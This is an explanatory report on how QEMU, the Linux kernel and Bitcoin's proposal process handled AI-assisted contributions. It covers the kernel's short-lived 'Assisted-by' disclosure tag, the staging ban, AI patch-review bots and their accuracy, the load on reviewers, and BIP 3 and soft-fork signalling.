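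It is hard to tell how many people obey these bans. LWN, a Linux news site, reported that when kernel developers debated their own rules in 2025, David Hildenbrand pointed to QEMU's ban, but Mark Brown worried that contributors would silently use AI whatever the policy was. AI use may also be getting harder for QEMU's reviewers to spot. In *Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age*, Bennée (2026) wrote that AI-written bug reports had become more plausible and harder to recognise as junk, and that one reporter had filed 120 seemingly valid issues within a few minutes.

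QEMU doesn't ban AI from its bug tracker, but asks people to disclose its use. Bennée, one of the three developers who had approved the ban on AI code, suggested that anyone who automates the search for bugs "might as well" propose a patch too. He didn't mention that QEMU's policy would require a person to write the patch. He added that if the patch grew into a massive redesign, the model might have misunderstood the code.

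## The Linux kernel's AI disclosure tag, 2025–2026

The Linux kernel project accepts AI-written code if a person signs for it. For most of 2026, it also asked that person to name the AI tool on an "Assisted-by:" line at the end of the patch description. Over about sixteen months, kernel developers proposed this disclosure rule, wrote it down, counted how many patches complied, and dropped it.

### The first proposals

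In June 2025 the kernel developer Sasha Levin gave a talk on using language models in kernel work, which Corbet (2025) covered in *Supporting kernel development with large language models*. Levin had written one kernel patch with a model. This came as a surprise to the maintainer who had accepted it, as Corbet (2025) reported in *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development*. (Jonathan Corbet writes for LWN and also maintains the kernel's documentation, so he was a participant in these events as well as their main chronicler.)

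Two disclosure proposals followed. David Alan Gilbert wanted a "Generated-by" tag for any tool that had created a patch, including Coccinelle, a conventional program that kernel developers have long used to make the same edit in many places. Levin wanted to reuse "Co-developed-by", a tag for co-authors. After Levin tried this on his own patch, David Hildenbrand suggested that a new tag such as "Assisted-by" would fit better.

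Supporters mostly wanted the tag for use after a patch was in the kernel. Kees Cook thought it would help if developers ever had to track down everything a particular tool had made. Steve Rostedt hoped to find patterns in the bugs that a tool introduced, and Laurent Pinchart was thinking of copyright claims. Jakub Kicinski, who helps maintain the networking code, objected that the information mattered only during review and that a permanent record of it was "just free advertising". Konstantin Ryabitsev preferred to put the disclosure in the cover letter, the email that introduces a series of patches. Kicinski and Ryabitsev were in the minority at the time, but the project ended up close to their position.

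Nobody settled how much help from a tool required disclosure. Levin asked whether code completion counted. Rostedt suggested that contributors should disclose AI use if a model had created "any algorithm" for them. That test is usable but leaves out much routine code.

Two other developers objected to the timing. Vlastimil Babka called Levin's patches "premature" because instructions for AI assistants would imply that the kernel project had already decided to accept the assistants' work. Lorenzo Stoakes wanted an official policy first and suggested discussing it at the Maintainers Summit in December.

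### The Tokyo summit

About 30 kernel developers attend the Maintainers Summit, which has no formal power to make rules but brings together most of the people who would have to apply them. LWN's *Leading items* (2025) reports on the meeting in Tokyo on 10 December 2025. Levin said there that he saw some consensus that a person must answer for every patch, that patches a machine produced without human involvement are unwelcome, that maintainers can refuse machine-generated contributions as they see fit, and that contributors should disclose their tools in some way.

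Rostedt said a court might rule against a model years after the kernel had accepted its code, which would mean a large clean-up. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable releases, replied that the existing sign-off covered the legal side. Ted Ts'o pointed out that people could already submit code that belonged to their employer, and that this had almost never caused trouble. Jiri Kosina thought it might become more common now that code was so easy to produce.

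Linus Torvalds considered all this hypothetical, because people weren't yet using models to write much kernel code. When Christian Brauner asked who in the room did so, about four people raised their hands.

Torvalds also doubted that the kernel needed a tag. He had written on the mailing list that November, "It's just another tool, guys" (quoted in *Zack's Kernel News*, Brown 2027). He thought the kernel's documentation should discuss tools in general and not treat AI as special. In Tokyo he said a contributor could mention the tool in the description of the change. He favoured encouraging disclosure but opposed hard rules on how to do it.

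Ts'o warned that the project couldn't rely on disclosure because some people might lie. Dan Williams answered that a rule would at least show that the community valued transparency. Levin thought a rule would also help because the models themselves would read the documentation and comply. Williams then proposed a rule that every change description mention leprechauns. Levin said he would write down the disclosure rule but would not try to enforce it.

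### The written rule

Levin posted his first version three days later, as a patch to the kernel's README file. Corbet asked him to move it into a file of its own, and Levin (2025) did so in *docs: add AI Coding Assistants documentation*. Corbet replied that he would apply the patch "if nobody screams", and on 6 January 2026 he reported that nobody had objected. The guide came out with Linux 7.0, according to *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (It's FOSS, 2026).

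Besides its rules on human sign-off, the guide said that contributions "should include" the new tag. Contributors had to name the AI tool, the model version and any specialised analysis tools. Levin's example was "Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse". Ordinary tools such as compilers and editors didn't belong on the line. The only purpose the guide gave was to help track "the evolving role of AI in the development process", which is much vaguer than the uses Cook, Rostedt and Pinchart had in mind.

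One kernel document recommended the tag, but the general guide to submitting patches required it from anyone who had used "any sort of advanced coding tool." Under the guide, leaving the tag out "may impede the acceptance of your work." The full text of this stricter rule appears in a later patch to delete it.

Levin added an instruction to the README that any AI coding assistant "MUST" read the guide before contributing. If this worked, an assistant would add the tag even when its user didn't know about the rule. But the user could still delete the tag before sending the patch.

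That January, Stoakes was pressing for language aimed at AI "slop", meaning poor work that people submit without checking. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that Torvalds replied that documentation would never solve the problem, because people who send slop don't label it. His objection also applied to the disclosure tag, since the honest contributors who would add it were mostly not the ones maintainers worried about.

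### Technical trouble

Kernel developers are supposed to check their patches for style and format mistakes with a script called checkpatch. On 10 March 2026 Bart Van Assche ran it on a patch tagged "Assisted-by: Gemini:gemini-3.1-pro". The script warned that the tag was non-standard and reported an error because "Gemini:gemini-3.1-pro" wasn't a valid email address. The script required an address because other kernel tags of this kind name a person.

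Levin (2026) posted a fix the next day, in *checkpatch: add support for Assisted-by tag*. For about two months before that, the project's own checker had given an error to contributors who followed the new rule but not to those who ignored it. The fix made the checker recognise the tag and warn if it was badly formatted, but could do nothing about a missing tag.

### The July argument

On 1 July, Brauner (2026) proposed in *coding-assistants: simplify attribution* to shorten the disclosure tag to "Assisted-by: LLM". He complained that the kernel's history had become a free advertising platform for AI companies and asked what anybody did with the details. He would have preferred to drop disclosure altogether because, he said, most people outside the core group of contributors didn't bother with it.

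Corbet replied that he recalled two reasons for naming the model. Developers could identify the commits (recorded changes) that a model might have tainted if a court ruled against it, or if it turned out to be prone to a particular kind of security flaw. He couldn't guess whether either would ever prove useful. He also found the tags on 706 commits, about 5% of the total, in 7.2-rc1, the first test version of the next release. "A rule that everybody ignores is less than useful," he wrote, and he wanted the project either to get serious about enforcing it or to drop it.

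Besides complaining, Kicinski had added a filter to his own setup that deleted the tags from patches as he applied them, so that at least the networking history would be "ads-free". He needed no one's approval, so one maintainer could cancel the rule's effect in a large part of the kernel even when contributors had followed it.

Kicinski also gave probably the best argument against the tag. He argued that it would be most useful on patches from inexperienced developers who trust whatever the model produces, but these developers tend to leave it off because they are ashamed or want full credit.

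Contributors had reason to expect worse treatment if they disclosed using AI. One developer normally tried to review small fixes from newcomers, but didn't bother if a patch "reeks of AI", because the point of reviewing such fixes was to get a person interested in kernel work. Another concluded that the tag penalised those who disclosed, "so obviously they won't". Someone replied that hiding AI use was also risky, since kernel development depends on trust and maintainers would be harder on anyone they caught deceiving them. That is true, but contributors face the penalty for disclosing immediately, and the penalty for hiding AI use only if somebody finds out.

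On 2 July Jeff Layton posted a patch to remove the requirement altogether. He argued that people didn't follow it consistently, that it advertised proprietary products, and that nobody knew why the project was collecting the information. Kroah-Hartman replied to the first point: "Then let's move to get people to follow it." He didn't care which model someone had used and only wanted a signal that would help him review their patch.

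Other developers tried to make the tag more informative or less annoying:

- Ts'o pointed out that some people might be using unreleased models whose names weren't public, so the version should be optional.
- Hildenbrand wanted to know how much of the work the model had done, from translating the description to "everything and I have no clue".
- Brauner would have let each subsystem set its own disclosure rule.
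- Layton suggested the cover letter, where contributors could explain how they had used a model in more detail than a tag allowed.

A participant also mentioned Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on many machines. The project requires contributors to disclose AI help but forbids crediting the tool with an "Assisted-by" line.

On 22 July Corbet (2026) reposted Brauner's shorter label with approvals from three other developers, but hesitated to apply it because he didn't think it was his role to set this sort of policy. He asked the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, where the policy had originated, whether it agreed, and also asked whether the change would stop maintainers from stripping the tags. In January a lack of strong objections had been enough for him to add the rule, but he now wanted positive evidence of consensus before shortening one line of it.

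### One patch in ten

Use of the tag had about doubled by the autumn. LWN counted 18,533 commits, excluding merges, in the Linux 7.3 cycle up to its seventh test version, and 1,884 of them (about 10%) carried the tag. At the 2026 Maintainers Summit, graphics subsystem maintainer Dave Airlie guessed that roughly 90% of contributors now used language models, according to Linux Stans.

Maintainers like Kicinski had removed some tags, so the 10% isn't an exact count of disclosures. The rise from 5% also doesn't show that people had become more honest, because more of them may have been using AI.

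The compliance rate depends on both the number of tags and the share of patches that involved AI, which has to be assumed. The table shows the rate for four assumed shares. It also shows the probability that an untagged patch was AI-assisted, assuming that every tag is truthful.

| Assumed share of patches made with AI | Share of those that carried the tag | Chance that an untagged patch was made with AI |
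|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51% | 11% |
| 30% | 34% | 22% |
| 50% | 20% | 44% |
| 90% | 11% | 89% |

The last row uses Airlie's figure of 90%, although his guess was about people, not patches. Someone who uses a model may still write many patches without it, so the true share of patches involving AI could be well below 90%. If it was 90%, about 16,680 of the patches involved AI, and nearly 14,800 of those had no tag. A reviewer who saw that a patch had no tag could then lower the estimated chance of AI involvement only from 90% to 89%, so checking for the tag would be of little use.

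If only 20% of patches involved AI, then about half of those carried the tag, and a missing tag would be some evidence that a patch didn't involve AI. The tag might therefore have worked acceptably in late 2025, when four people raised their hands in Tokyo, if contributors had complied at the same rate then. It became less useful as AI use became normal.

A reviewer who saw the tag knew that a model had helped and could ask how. The tag was a poor guide to quality, though, because of the pattern Kicinski described. Suppose that one AI-assisted patch in ten comes from somebody who doesn't understand it, and that these people add the tag 3% of the time while everyone else adds it 12% of the time. (These numbers are invented, but they give about the same overall compliance as the last row of the table.) Patches that their authors don't understand would then make up less than 3% of the tagged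 patches and about 11% of the untagged AI-assisted ones. A reviewer who gave tagged patches the closest scrutiny would be concentrating on the AI-assisted patches that their authors were most likely to understand.

Missing tags affect some of the later uses that Corbet remembered more than others. If a court ruled against a model, developers could use the tags to find perhaps one in nine of the affected patches, and they could not certify the rest of the kernel as clean. A search for a model's typical bugs doesn't need every patch, and the roughly 1,900 tagged commits are a decent sample, although they over-represent careful people.

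In September, Torvalds joked that AI was an easy thing to blame for an unusually large test version of Linux 7.3. Constantin (2026), in *Torvalds blames AI for Linux 7.3-rc2, mostly in jest*, noted that the kernel already had a tag that could be used to check whether AI was responsible. However, counting the tagged patches would have given only a minimum number of AI-assisted patches and would not have shown why there were more patches than usual.

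### The Prague summit

The 2026 summit met in Prague on 8 October, and discussion of language models took up most of the day. Linux Stans, summarising LWN's report, says some contributors had left the tag off because they had never read the rule, while others knew the rule but kept quiet, partly for fear of a backlash. Few maintainers were asking contributors about AI use, so there was little enforcement behind the threat in the submission guide.

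Corbet repeated that the project should enforce the rule or drop it. Torvalds thought many people were ashamed of using the tools, and he worried that a mandatory tag might put them off AI entirely. According to LWN's report, as quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), he had first used a model on kernel code the week before, to revise an old patch, and the result had left him unwilling to work without one.

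Shuah Khan still found the disclosure tag useful, but everyone else in the room thought it had served its purpose. Thomas Gleixner half-joked that the kernel needed a "Not-assisted-by" tag. Arnd Bergmann liked the idea because it would help him decide whom to spend time helping. In a project where most people use AI, it would also mean that only the minority had to label their work. But contributors would have an incentive to add the tag falsely, and reviewers couldn't verify it, just as they can't verify the existing one.

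Summit attendees agreed to remove the requirement. Maintainers still wanted to know how a contributor had made a patch, and the suggestion was to explain this in the cover letter.

### Pinchart's objection

The next day Levin, who had written the rule, posted the patch to remove it. More than 50 messages followed. Pinchart argued that the kernel still needed a way to set expectations about AI use, even if some contributors would ignore them. Williams had made much the same argument in Tokyo. On this view, low compliance alone doesn't justify removing the rule, because it still informs contributors who want to behave well and gives maintainers something to cite when a contributor has concealed their use of AI.

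Torvalds replied on 13 October that in that case Pinchart should give up his text editor and compilers and write his patches in assembler, the low-level language that compilers produce. He rejected "this whole idiotic concept" of forbidding AI for particular purposes, as quoted in Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026). He expected contributors to understand what they submitted, whatever tools they used.

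This is a good argument against a ban, but Pinchart was asking for disclosure. The comparison with compilers is also weaker than it looks, because a compiler follows fixed rules and its user has normally written the source code and can explain it. A person can submit a model's patch without understanding any of it, which maintainers had been worrying about since 2025. Torvalds could answer that the label doesn't show whether the person understood the patch, so a reviewer has to ask questions either way. The July discussion supports that answer, since Kicinski considered it "100 times more important" that contributors explain in plain English how they found a bug, whether they had triggered it and what it does to users.

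### After the tag

Levin's revised patch removed the rule from the contribution documents and the tag from checkpatch. Kroah-Hartman, who in July had wanted people to follow the rule, now supported its removal. Linuxiac reported that the change was still pending on 16 October. By early November the kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* guide no longer contained the attribution section or any mention of the tag, so the project had merged the removal within about three weeks. The rules on human sign-off remained.

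Levin's patch did not change the kernel's separate document on tool-generated content, which Pinchart had cited in July because it still included a request for contributors to disclose their use of such tools. That request remains in place but has no fixed format.

Contributors may answer more honestly in a cover letter, because it doesn't attach an AI label to their name in the permanent history. But anyone who concealed AI use before can still do so. *Corporate Linux*, a blog post hostile to the decision, complains that when serious defects turn up, it will be hard to tell whether a model introduced them. If AI use was anywhere near as common as Airlie guessed, the tag didn't make this easy to tell for most patches either.

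The change makes AI use harder to trace even when developers disclose it. Cover letters stay in the mailing list archives, not the code's history, so anyone looking for one model's work will have to search old email. Torvalds had introduced the sign-off in 2004 partly to spare developers that kind of search. It is also no longer possible to measure disclosure by counting tags, as Corbet did in July.

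## Rules set by individual kernel maintainers

The kernel-wide disclosure tag depended on maintainers who hadn't asked for it, and some ignored or deleted it. Rules for a single subsystem avoid this problem because the maintainer who writes them also rejects the patches that break them.

Several subsystems, including networking, already list their terms in a "profile", a file in the kernel's documentation. On 2 July 2026, during the argument over the tag, Christian Brauner proposed that the kernel drop AI attribution as a general rule and let subsystems require it in their profiles. The memory management maintainers could then write as detailed a profile as they liked, and Brauner wouldn't have to chase people in his own subsystems. Hildenbrand, who works on memory management, doubted that separate tags for separate subsystems would help, though he could accept local rules about what to explain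 in a cover letter. He agreed that nobody could enforce disclosure, but thought it was still easy to catch the people he was concerned about, those who used AI irresponsibly.

### The staging ban

On 3 August 2026 Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's drivers/staging directory, announced on the staging mailing list that he would reject any patch to the directory that a language model had generated. He was responding to a recent "onslaught" of them, according to It's FOSS's *While Torvalds Makes Peace With AI in Linux*. The directory holds drivers that don't yet meet the kernel's standards. Developers clean them up until they can move to the main part of the kernel, and eventually delete those that nobody improves.

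Kroah-Hartman had been losing patience for some weeks. On 16 July a developer who had submitted a 61-patch clean-up of one staging driver told him that a model had suggested changes, drafted some of the descriptions and helped replace some cryptographic code. Kroah-Hartman replied that the documentation required the developer to say so in the patches. Ten days later he objected to three fixes for a driver outside staging. A model had found the bugs and written the patches and their descriptions, while the submitter had built the code, reviewed it and signed off on it. Apart from the missing tag, this roughly followed the kernel-wide rules, but Kroah-Hartman complained that "the LLM did _all_ the work here" and that the submitter couldn't rely on it being correct.

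Kroah-Hartman uses AI himself. It's FOSS describes his "clanker" branch, which began as an experiment with an AI-assisted bug-finding tool and turned up real bugs in the kernel's file-sharing code. His reason for the ban is specific to staging, which he keeps as a place for new developers to learn and has compared to a gym. Its many simple clean-ups let them practise preparing a patch and answering reviewers. Linux Pro Magazine's *The Linux Kernel Dev Staging Area Now Rejects AI-Generated Patches* (2026) quotes him as writing that anyone who uses a model for this work is "EXPLICITLY defeating the whole purpose of it existing". The project already rejected bulk style fixes from conventional tools for the same reason.

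This argument would still hold if the tools improved, unlike most arguments for banning AI-written code. QEMU's developers expected to relax their ban once the law and the tools improved, and a ban based on poor quality loses its justification when the quality rises. A flawless model would make the staging problem worse, since it could quickly finish every exercise and leave newcomers nothing to practise on. The argument depends on the kernel still needing people who can do this work by hand. If kernel development came to consist mainly of directing models, staging would be training people for the wrong job. Kroah-Hartman answers that models are becoming suitable for the heavy work, but only when used by people who know enough to judge the result.

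Some people run staging drivers on real machines, so the ban has an exception for genuine security fixes. The submitter must have tested the fix on the hardware the driver controls and must describe how they tested it. They must also be ready to show that the bug can be reproduced and could affect a user, according to a news item on the Russian site Linux.org.ru, *В drivers/staging ядра Linux перестанут принимать созданные LLM патчи* (2026). Kroah-Hartman estimated that at least a third of the results from even the best current tools were wrong or harmful. This part of the policy could reasonably change as models improve.

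Kroah-Hartman also warned contributors not to hide their use of a model, because it was "VERY obvious" when they had used one. Some newcomers will probably hide it successfully, but they mostly harm themselves by skipping the exercise.

The staging ban needed no vote or kernel-wide change. In October, Torvalds dismissed the idea of forbidding AI for particular purposes, which is roughly what the staging ban does, but he was arguing about rules for the entire kernel.

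### What the review bots do with a patch

Other maintainers use language models to review patches. Much of this work began with Chris Mason, a kernel developer at Meta, who wrote open source prompts (instructions for a model) for reviewing kernel patches. In February 2026 he changed them so that the model splits a large patch into smaller tasks and reviews each one separately. In a message quoted in Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Developer Chris Mason's New Initiative*, he wrote that this caught more bugs and often cost less.

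Two systems grew out of these prompts, and even contributors confuse them. Nicolai Buchwitz, who was trying to document the tools for networking developers in April, acknowledged that his example of one system came from the other.

The first is Sashiko, which Roman Gushchin of Google announced on 17 March. It handles a patch in four steps:

1. It picks up the patch from a public mailing list.
2. It gives a language model the patch along with general prompts and prompts for the subsystem concerned.
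3. The model goes over the patch several times, looking for a different kind of problem each time, such as design errors, security holes, or mistakes in how parallel tasks share data.
4. Sashiko publishes the findings on its website. Subsystems can also opt in to email, and choose whether it goes only to the author, to the maintainers as well, or to everyone on the list.

The repeated passes are there because current models are bad at spotting several kinds of problem at once, according to a message in a May discussion of Sashiko. An average review used 3.5 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per patch. At that rate, reviewing every patch in the Linux 7.3 cycle once would take about 65 billion tokens. By the same message's estimate, a weaker model on the writer's own hardware could process a few hundred tokens per second. At 300 per second, one patch would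 take more than three hours and the whole release nearly seven years.

Google pays for Sashiko's computing, according to the Linux Foundation's *About Sashiko*. The code is open source and belongs to the Linux Foundation, but the public service runs on Google's proprietary model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. In *Development tools*, Corbet (2026) expected the free computing to end at some point and hoped that kernel developers would still be able to review code themselves when it did.

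The networking subsystem runs the second system. Linux 7.0 was the first development cycle in which this system reviewed every submission. It first collects the code and history relevant to the patch so that the model doesn't have to search for them. *Running AI Reviews Locally*, from networking's automatic testing system, NIPA, explains that the model then writes its findings to a file as an email reply. Networking maintainers try to screen these replies for mistakes.

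By August, the networking subsystem was running several leading models on each patch with funding from Meta. In an 18 August email quoted by the social media user davidgerard, Jakub Kicinski wrote that using several models "eliminates some hallucinations". He had noticed another advantage in April, when he told Gushchin that Gemini easily found a certain misuse of the kernel interface that gives devices direct access to memory, and that other companies' models all missed it.

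These two advantages partly conflict. Suppose two models each find half of the bugs, independently of each other. Reporting everything either model finds would catch 75% of the bugs but include both models' false alarms. Reporting only what both find would remove most of the false alarms but catch only 25% of the bugs, and it would miss the memory-access errors that only Gemini found.

### How often the findings are right

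Gushchin (2026), in *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*, tested the Sashiko review bot on 1,000 recent kernel changes that developers later had to fix. Sashiko found 53% of the bugs, up from a little over 30% a couple of months earlier. Human reviewers had missed all of these bugs, so the bot adds something to human review. The test can't show whether it could replace human review, because it left out bugs that people caught before the code went in. It also left out bugs that nobody has found yet.

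Gushchin had no comparable figure for false alarms. He judged from reading the bot's reviews that it was "rarely dead wrong" but sometimes raised too many trivial points. Measuring the false alarm rate properly would take a set of patches known to be free of bugs, and he was still asking for one. He could make the bot more cautious, but it would then find fewer bugs.

Kicinski (2026), in *netdev development stats for 7.0 (and some AI review thoughts)*, estimated from internal graphs that about 13% of the AI reviews of networking patches were completely wrong or not worth reporting. This is much lower than Kroah-Hartman's "at least a third", but the two figures describe different tasks. The networking bot examines new patches, whereas Kroah-Hartman meant supposed security holes in existing code, where a model has far more places to wrongly report one.

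Kicinski also found that the average patch series went through 2.24 versions before it was finished, up from 1.96 in the previous cycle. He attributed the increase to the AI catching more problems. Another likely cause is that the bot investigates possible problems in a partly random order, so a contributor who fixes everything on its first list may get a different list for the next version. Single patches needed slightly fewer versions than before, and one unusually quiet cycle over the winter holidays isn't much evidence either way. Still, a tool that finds more bugs can add to reviewers' work if people read each new version. Kicinski's main worry was that AI reviews would discourage human ones, which had declined slightly.

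### What authority a finding has

Neither bot can accept or reject a patch, so their findings matter because maintainers choose to act on them. Andrew Morton, the memory management maintainer, expects contributors to read Sashiko's reviews of their patches and respond. A contributor can reply that the bot is wrong, but ignoring it may delay the patch. This resembles rough consensus, where an objection counts until somebody answers it, except that a bot can produce objections almost without limit. If maintainers didn't screen these objections, the work of answering them would fall on contributors.

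In May, developers argued over whether to record Sashiko's reviews in the kernel's permanent history. Krzysztof Kozlowski considered this clutter, because the analysis of "some arbitrary and completely closed-source tool" would mean nothing to him a year later. Gushchin objected that Sashiko is open source. But Kozlowski's complaint still applies to the model that writes the reviews, which Google can change or withdraw. A "Reviewed-by" line from a person at least names someone developers can question later.

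Kernel developers who object to AI review have little power over it. In *Linus Torvalds rebukes anti-AI stances in the Linux kernel code review process*, Ferreira (2026) traces Torvalds's July outburst to a dispute over Sashiko, an AI review bot. Torvalds wrote that Linux "is not one of those anti-AI projects" and that people who disliked this could fork it or leave. A subsystem can decline Sashiko's emails, but the bot still reviews every patch on the main kernel list and publishes the results.

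Kicinski's August email suggested giving the models more to do, such as editing patch descriptions and handling routine complaints about procedure. They might also apply patches that trusted people had already reviewed, so a model would carry out the last step before the code entered the networking tree.

### The procedure for AI-found bugs

People, usually from outside the project, also use models to search existing kernel code for bugs. The Linux kernel guide to AI assistants now has a mandatory procedure for this. The procedure is addressed to the assistant, and each step moves work from the maintainer to the reporter.

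| What the assistant must do | What the maintainer no longer has to do |
|---|---|
| Read the full process documentation, not passages found by keyword | Explain the rules to each reporter |
| Note which version of the code contains the bug | Work out which code the report describes |
| Try to build a reproducer (a test that triggers the bug) unless the bug is trivial, and stop if the bug turns out not to be real | Investigate bugs that don't exist |
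| Write a fix | Design and write the repair |
| Build and test the fix, and discard it if it fails | Send back patches that don't work |
| Describe the problem and the solution, and identify the change that caused the bug | Reconstruct the bug's history |
| Find the right maintainers with the kernel's own script | Forward misdirected reports |
| State what it could not build, test or reproduce | Discover the gaps by trial and error |
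| Use the kernel's threat model to judge whether the bug is a vulnerability | Sort ordinary bugs out of the security reports |
| Leave the result for a person to review, and never send anything itself | Read reports that no person has checked |

This procedure is easier to enforce than the disclosure tag was, because a maintainer can see at once that a report has no reproducer or fix. The guide warns that maintainers may ignore a report without a reproducer. Maintainers don't need to know whether a model was involved, since an unverified report wastes their time whoever wrote it.

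The weakest step is probably testing the fix. If there is no reproducer, the assistant may repeat its whole analysis instead, so an error in the first analysis can recur and let a bad fix pass. Even a working reproducer might trigger the bug only under conditions no user would encounter, which is why Kroah-Hartman asks for more than a reproducer in staging.

The guide also requires a fix, on the grounds that an assistant that can find a bug can fix it "except in a few very rare cases". In April Gushchin guessed that models could write a patch for fewer than half of the problems that Sashiko found. Models have improved since then, but if his guess was even roughly right, the rule will also produce bad fixes that are presented confidently. A plausible but wrong fix may be more work for a maintainer than a clear report with no fix.

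### The load on reviewers

AI-found bugs had changed the kernel's release cycle by the summer. Slashdot's *AI Reviews Bring 'New Normal' to Linux Release Candidates* reported that in August Torvalds called the large number of late fixes "the new normal" and attributed many of them to AI review. In his email that month, Kicinski described the networking maintainers as "completely overwhelmed". By September the kernel was approaching 2,000 recorded vulnerabilities per release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*.

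Torvalds was more hopeful in November. He wrote that the second test version of Linux 7.4 was large partly because he had left some code out of the first and partly because of "various AI fixes". Alexei Starovoitov, the lead developer of BPF, which runs small sandboxed programs inside the kernel, had told him that fixes there were now arriving faster than new bug reports. Torvalds thought this might be the start of a wider improvement, though most other areas hadn't reached that point. The Register reported his remarks on 9 November, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026).

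That same week Lorenzo Stoakes, who had pressed for wording against AI "slop" in January, cut back his reviewing, as Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* reported on 11 November. He kept the areas he maintains, though some headlines made it sound like a resignation. He stopped reviewing other memory-management code, including the parts in Rust, because he no longer had time "given the current throughput in the kernel resulting from AI-generated series", according to TechPowerUp's *Long-Time Linux Kernel Maintainer Inundated With AI-Generated Submissions Steps Down*. He told The Register that AI-generated work had gone from something he saw once a week to "half of what I see in review".

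Torvalds and Stoakes could both be right, because Torvalds was passing on a claim about bug reports in one subsystem and Stoakes was talking about patches awaiting review in another. A fix that closes a bug report is also a patch that somebody has to review. But Fikar writes in *Linus Torvalds již vidí světlo na konci tunelu* that most of the fixes in the November test version were only one or two lines long, while Stoakes was complaining about whole series of patches.

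The queues of bug reports and new patches may also develop differently. The kernel contains a limited number of old bugs, so reports of them should eventually decline if developers fix them faster than new code adds more. People can generate new patches without any such limit. Kroah-Hartman can refuse them for staging, and the networking maintainers can have models read them first, but neither measure replaces a reviewer like Stoakes who decides to do less.

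## Bitcoin: the proposal process, contested upgrades and a deleted AI rule

The editors of Bitcoin Improvement Proposals (BIPs) can only keep a proposal out of their archive, whereas a kernel maintainer can keep a patch out of the kernel itself. In October 2025 the person drafting a new rulebook for BIPs added a ban on AI-written text, then deleted it seven weeks later, before the rulebook took effect.

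### What a published BIP is worth

The rulebook is BIP 3, written by Mark Erhardt, a BIP editor known as Murch. Under BIP 3, a published BIP is a personal recommendation from its authors. It may go unused, or it may change the rules that the whole network enforces. The archive doesn't track adoption. Murch instead encourages each project to list the BIPs it implements, as Bitcoin Core, the most widely used Bitcoin program, already does.

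BIP 39 describes how to turn the secret behind a Bitcoin wallet into a list of ordinary words that the owner can write down. Its header carried the summary "Unanimously discourage for implementation", but wallet makers implemented it anyway, and it became one of the most widely used BIPs. Critics were still citing the summary in *BIP 3 and issues on BIPs* after BIP 3 took effect.

### Review criteria from BIP 1 to BIP 3

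Amir Taaki's BIP 1 (2011) let the editor reject a proposal that duplicated earlier work, was technically unsound, lacked a proper motivation, ignored backward compatibility or went against "the Bitcoin philosophy". To be accepted, a proposal also had to be a net improvement and not complicate the protocol unduly. The author had to supply a reference implementation (working code for the proposed feature) but could write it after acceptance.

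Luke Dashjr, for years the main BIP editor, wrote BIP 2 in 2016. According to its text on bips.dev, authors first had to ask the community whether an idea had any chance, then present a draft to the mailing list, and only then submit it. They could not number their own proposals. The editor had to check that the idea made technical sense, even if it seemed unlikely to be accepted. BIP 2 also required code earlier in the process than before, as an author needed a working implementation, where applicable, before marking a BIP as "Proposed".

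BIP 2's main new feature was a comment system. Each BIP got a wiki page for reviews, and the BIP's header summarised their tone. The verdict on BIP 39 came from this summary. Few BIPs received any comments, and hardly any received more than two, so one or two people could determine the summary at the top of a document. Murch dropped the system in BIP 3 and left readers to evaluate BIPs themselves. He deleted the links to empty comment pages but let authors keep the pages that had content.

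BIP 3 also reduced the number of possible statuses from nine to four. A "Draft" becomes "Complete" when its authors have finished their planned work and recommend adoption. By then, a BIP that specifies a technical feature must have a working reference implementation and comprehensive test vectors, which are sample inputs paired with the correct outputs. Two teams can run the same vectors to check that their programs agree. Agreement matters more in Bitcoin than in most software, because programs that disagree about whether a payment is valid can split the network. Passing the tests doesn't show that a feature is safe or that anyone wants it.

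A Complete BIP becomes "Deployed" when somebody shows that people are using it, for example by pointing to an established project that has released software supporting it. One person running a modified copy might not count, though a small project with a few dozen users could. "Closed" covers BIPs that people have stopped working on, whether the author withdrew them or users moved to something better.

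Spears (2026) reports in *Bitcoin's BIP process gets first overhaul in 9 years* that by early 2024 proposals had waited months for review because Dashjr was the only editor and lacked the time. The project appointed five more editors that April. Under BIP 3, editors do more than check topic and formatting, which Spears gives as the limit of their role. They still check technical soundness and should withhold a number if there is a lack of interest in a proposal. Melvin Carvalho, who had IETF experience, found this subjective and asked editors to give at least a sentence of explanation when they refused a number.

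BIPs that set procedures, including BIP 3 itself, need rough consensus on the mailing list. By Murch's definition, a proposal has rough consensus if it has been open to discussion for at least a month, the discussion has had meaningful engagement, and nobody still holds an unaddressed, substantiated objection. People can overrule an objection if they generally agree that it has been answered or is merely obstructive, but they must give clear reasons.

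### Soft forks and who can stop them

The network's own rules depend on nodes, which are computers that check every transaction, and miners, who use computing power to bundle transactions into blocks, about one every ten minutes. Nodes follow the valid chain of blocks that took the most computing work.

A soft fork makes the rules for valid blocks stricter. Nodes that haven't upgraded still accept blocks made under the new rules, because those blocks also satisfy the old rules. A hard fork permits something the old rules forbid, so nodes that don't upgrade end up on a different chain.

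A soft fork goes smoothly if most mining power enforces it. If miners with 55% of the power reject blocks that break the new rule, their chain will outgrow the other one, and nodes that haven't upgraded will eventually switch to it. If miners with 2.5% of the power reject them, they will produce about one block for every 39 on the other chain, and only nodes that enforce the new rule will follow them. For this reason developers usually ask miners to signal their readiness by setting a marker in the blocks they produce. The share of blocks with the marker has to reach a threshold within a period of 2,016 blocks, or about two weeks.

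| Soft fork | Threshold | Signalling blocks needed out of 2,016 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SegWit (2017) | 95% | 1,916 | Stalled for months, then took effect after users threatened to enforce it |
| Taproot (2021) | 90% | 1,815 | Reached the threshold within weeks |
| BIP 110 (2026) | 55% | 1,109 | 51 blocks signalled, and the chain split |

SegWit moved signatures into a separate part of each block, which made room for more transactions. Its developers used BIP 9, a standard signalling procedure with a 95% threshold. The threshold was meant to check that miners were ready, but it also let miners with slightly over 5% of the mining power block the change. Signalling began in November 2016, and support was still far short of 95% the following spring.

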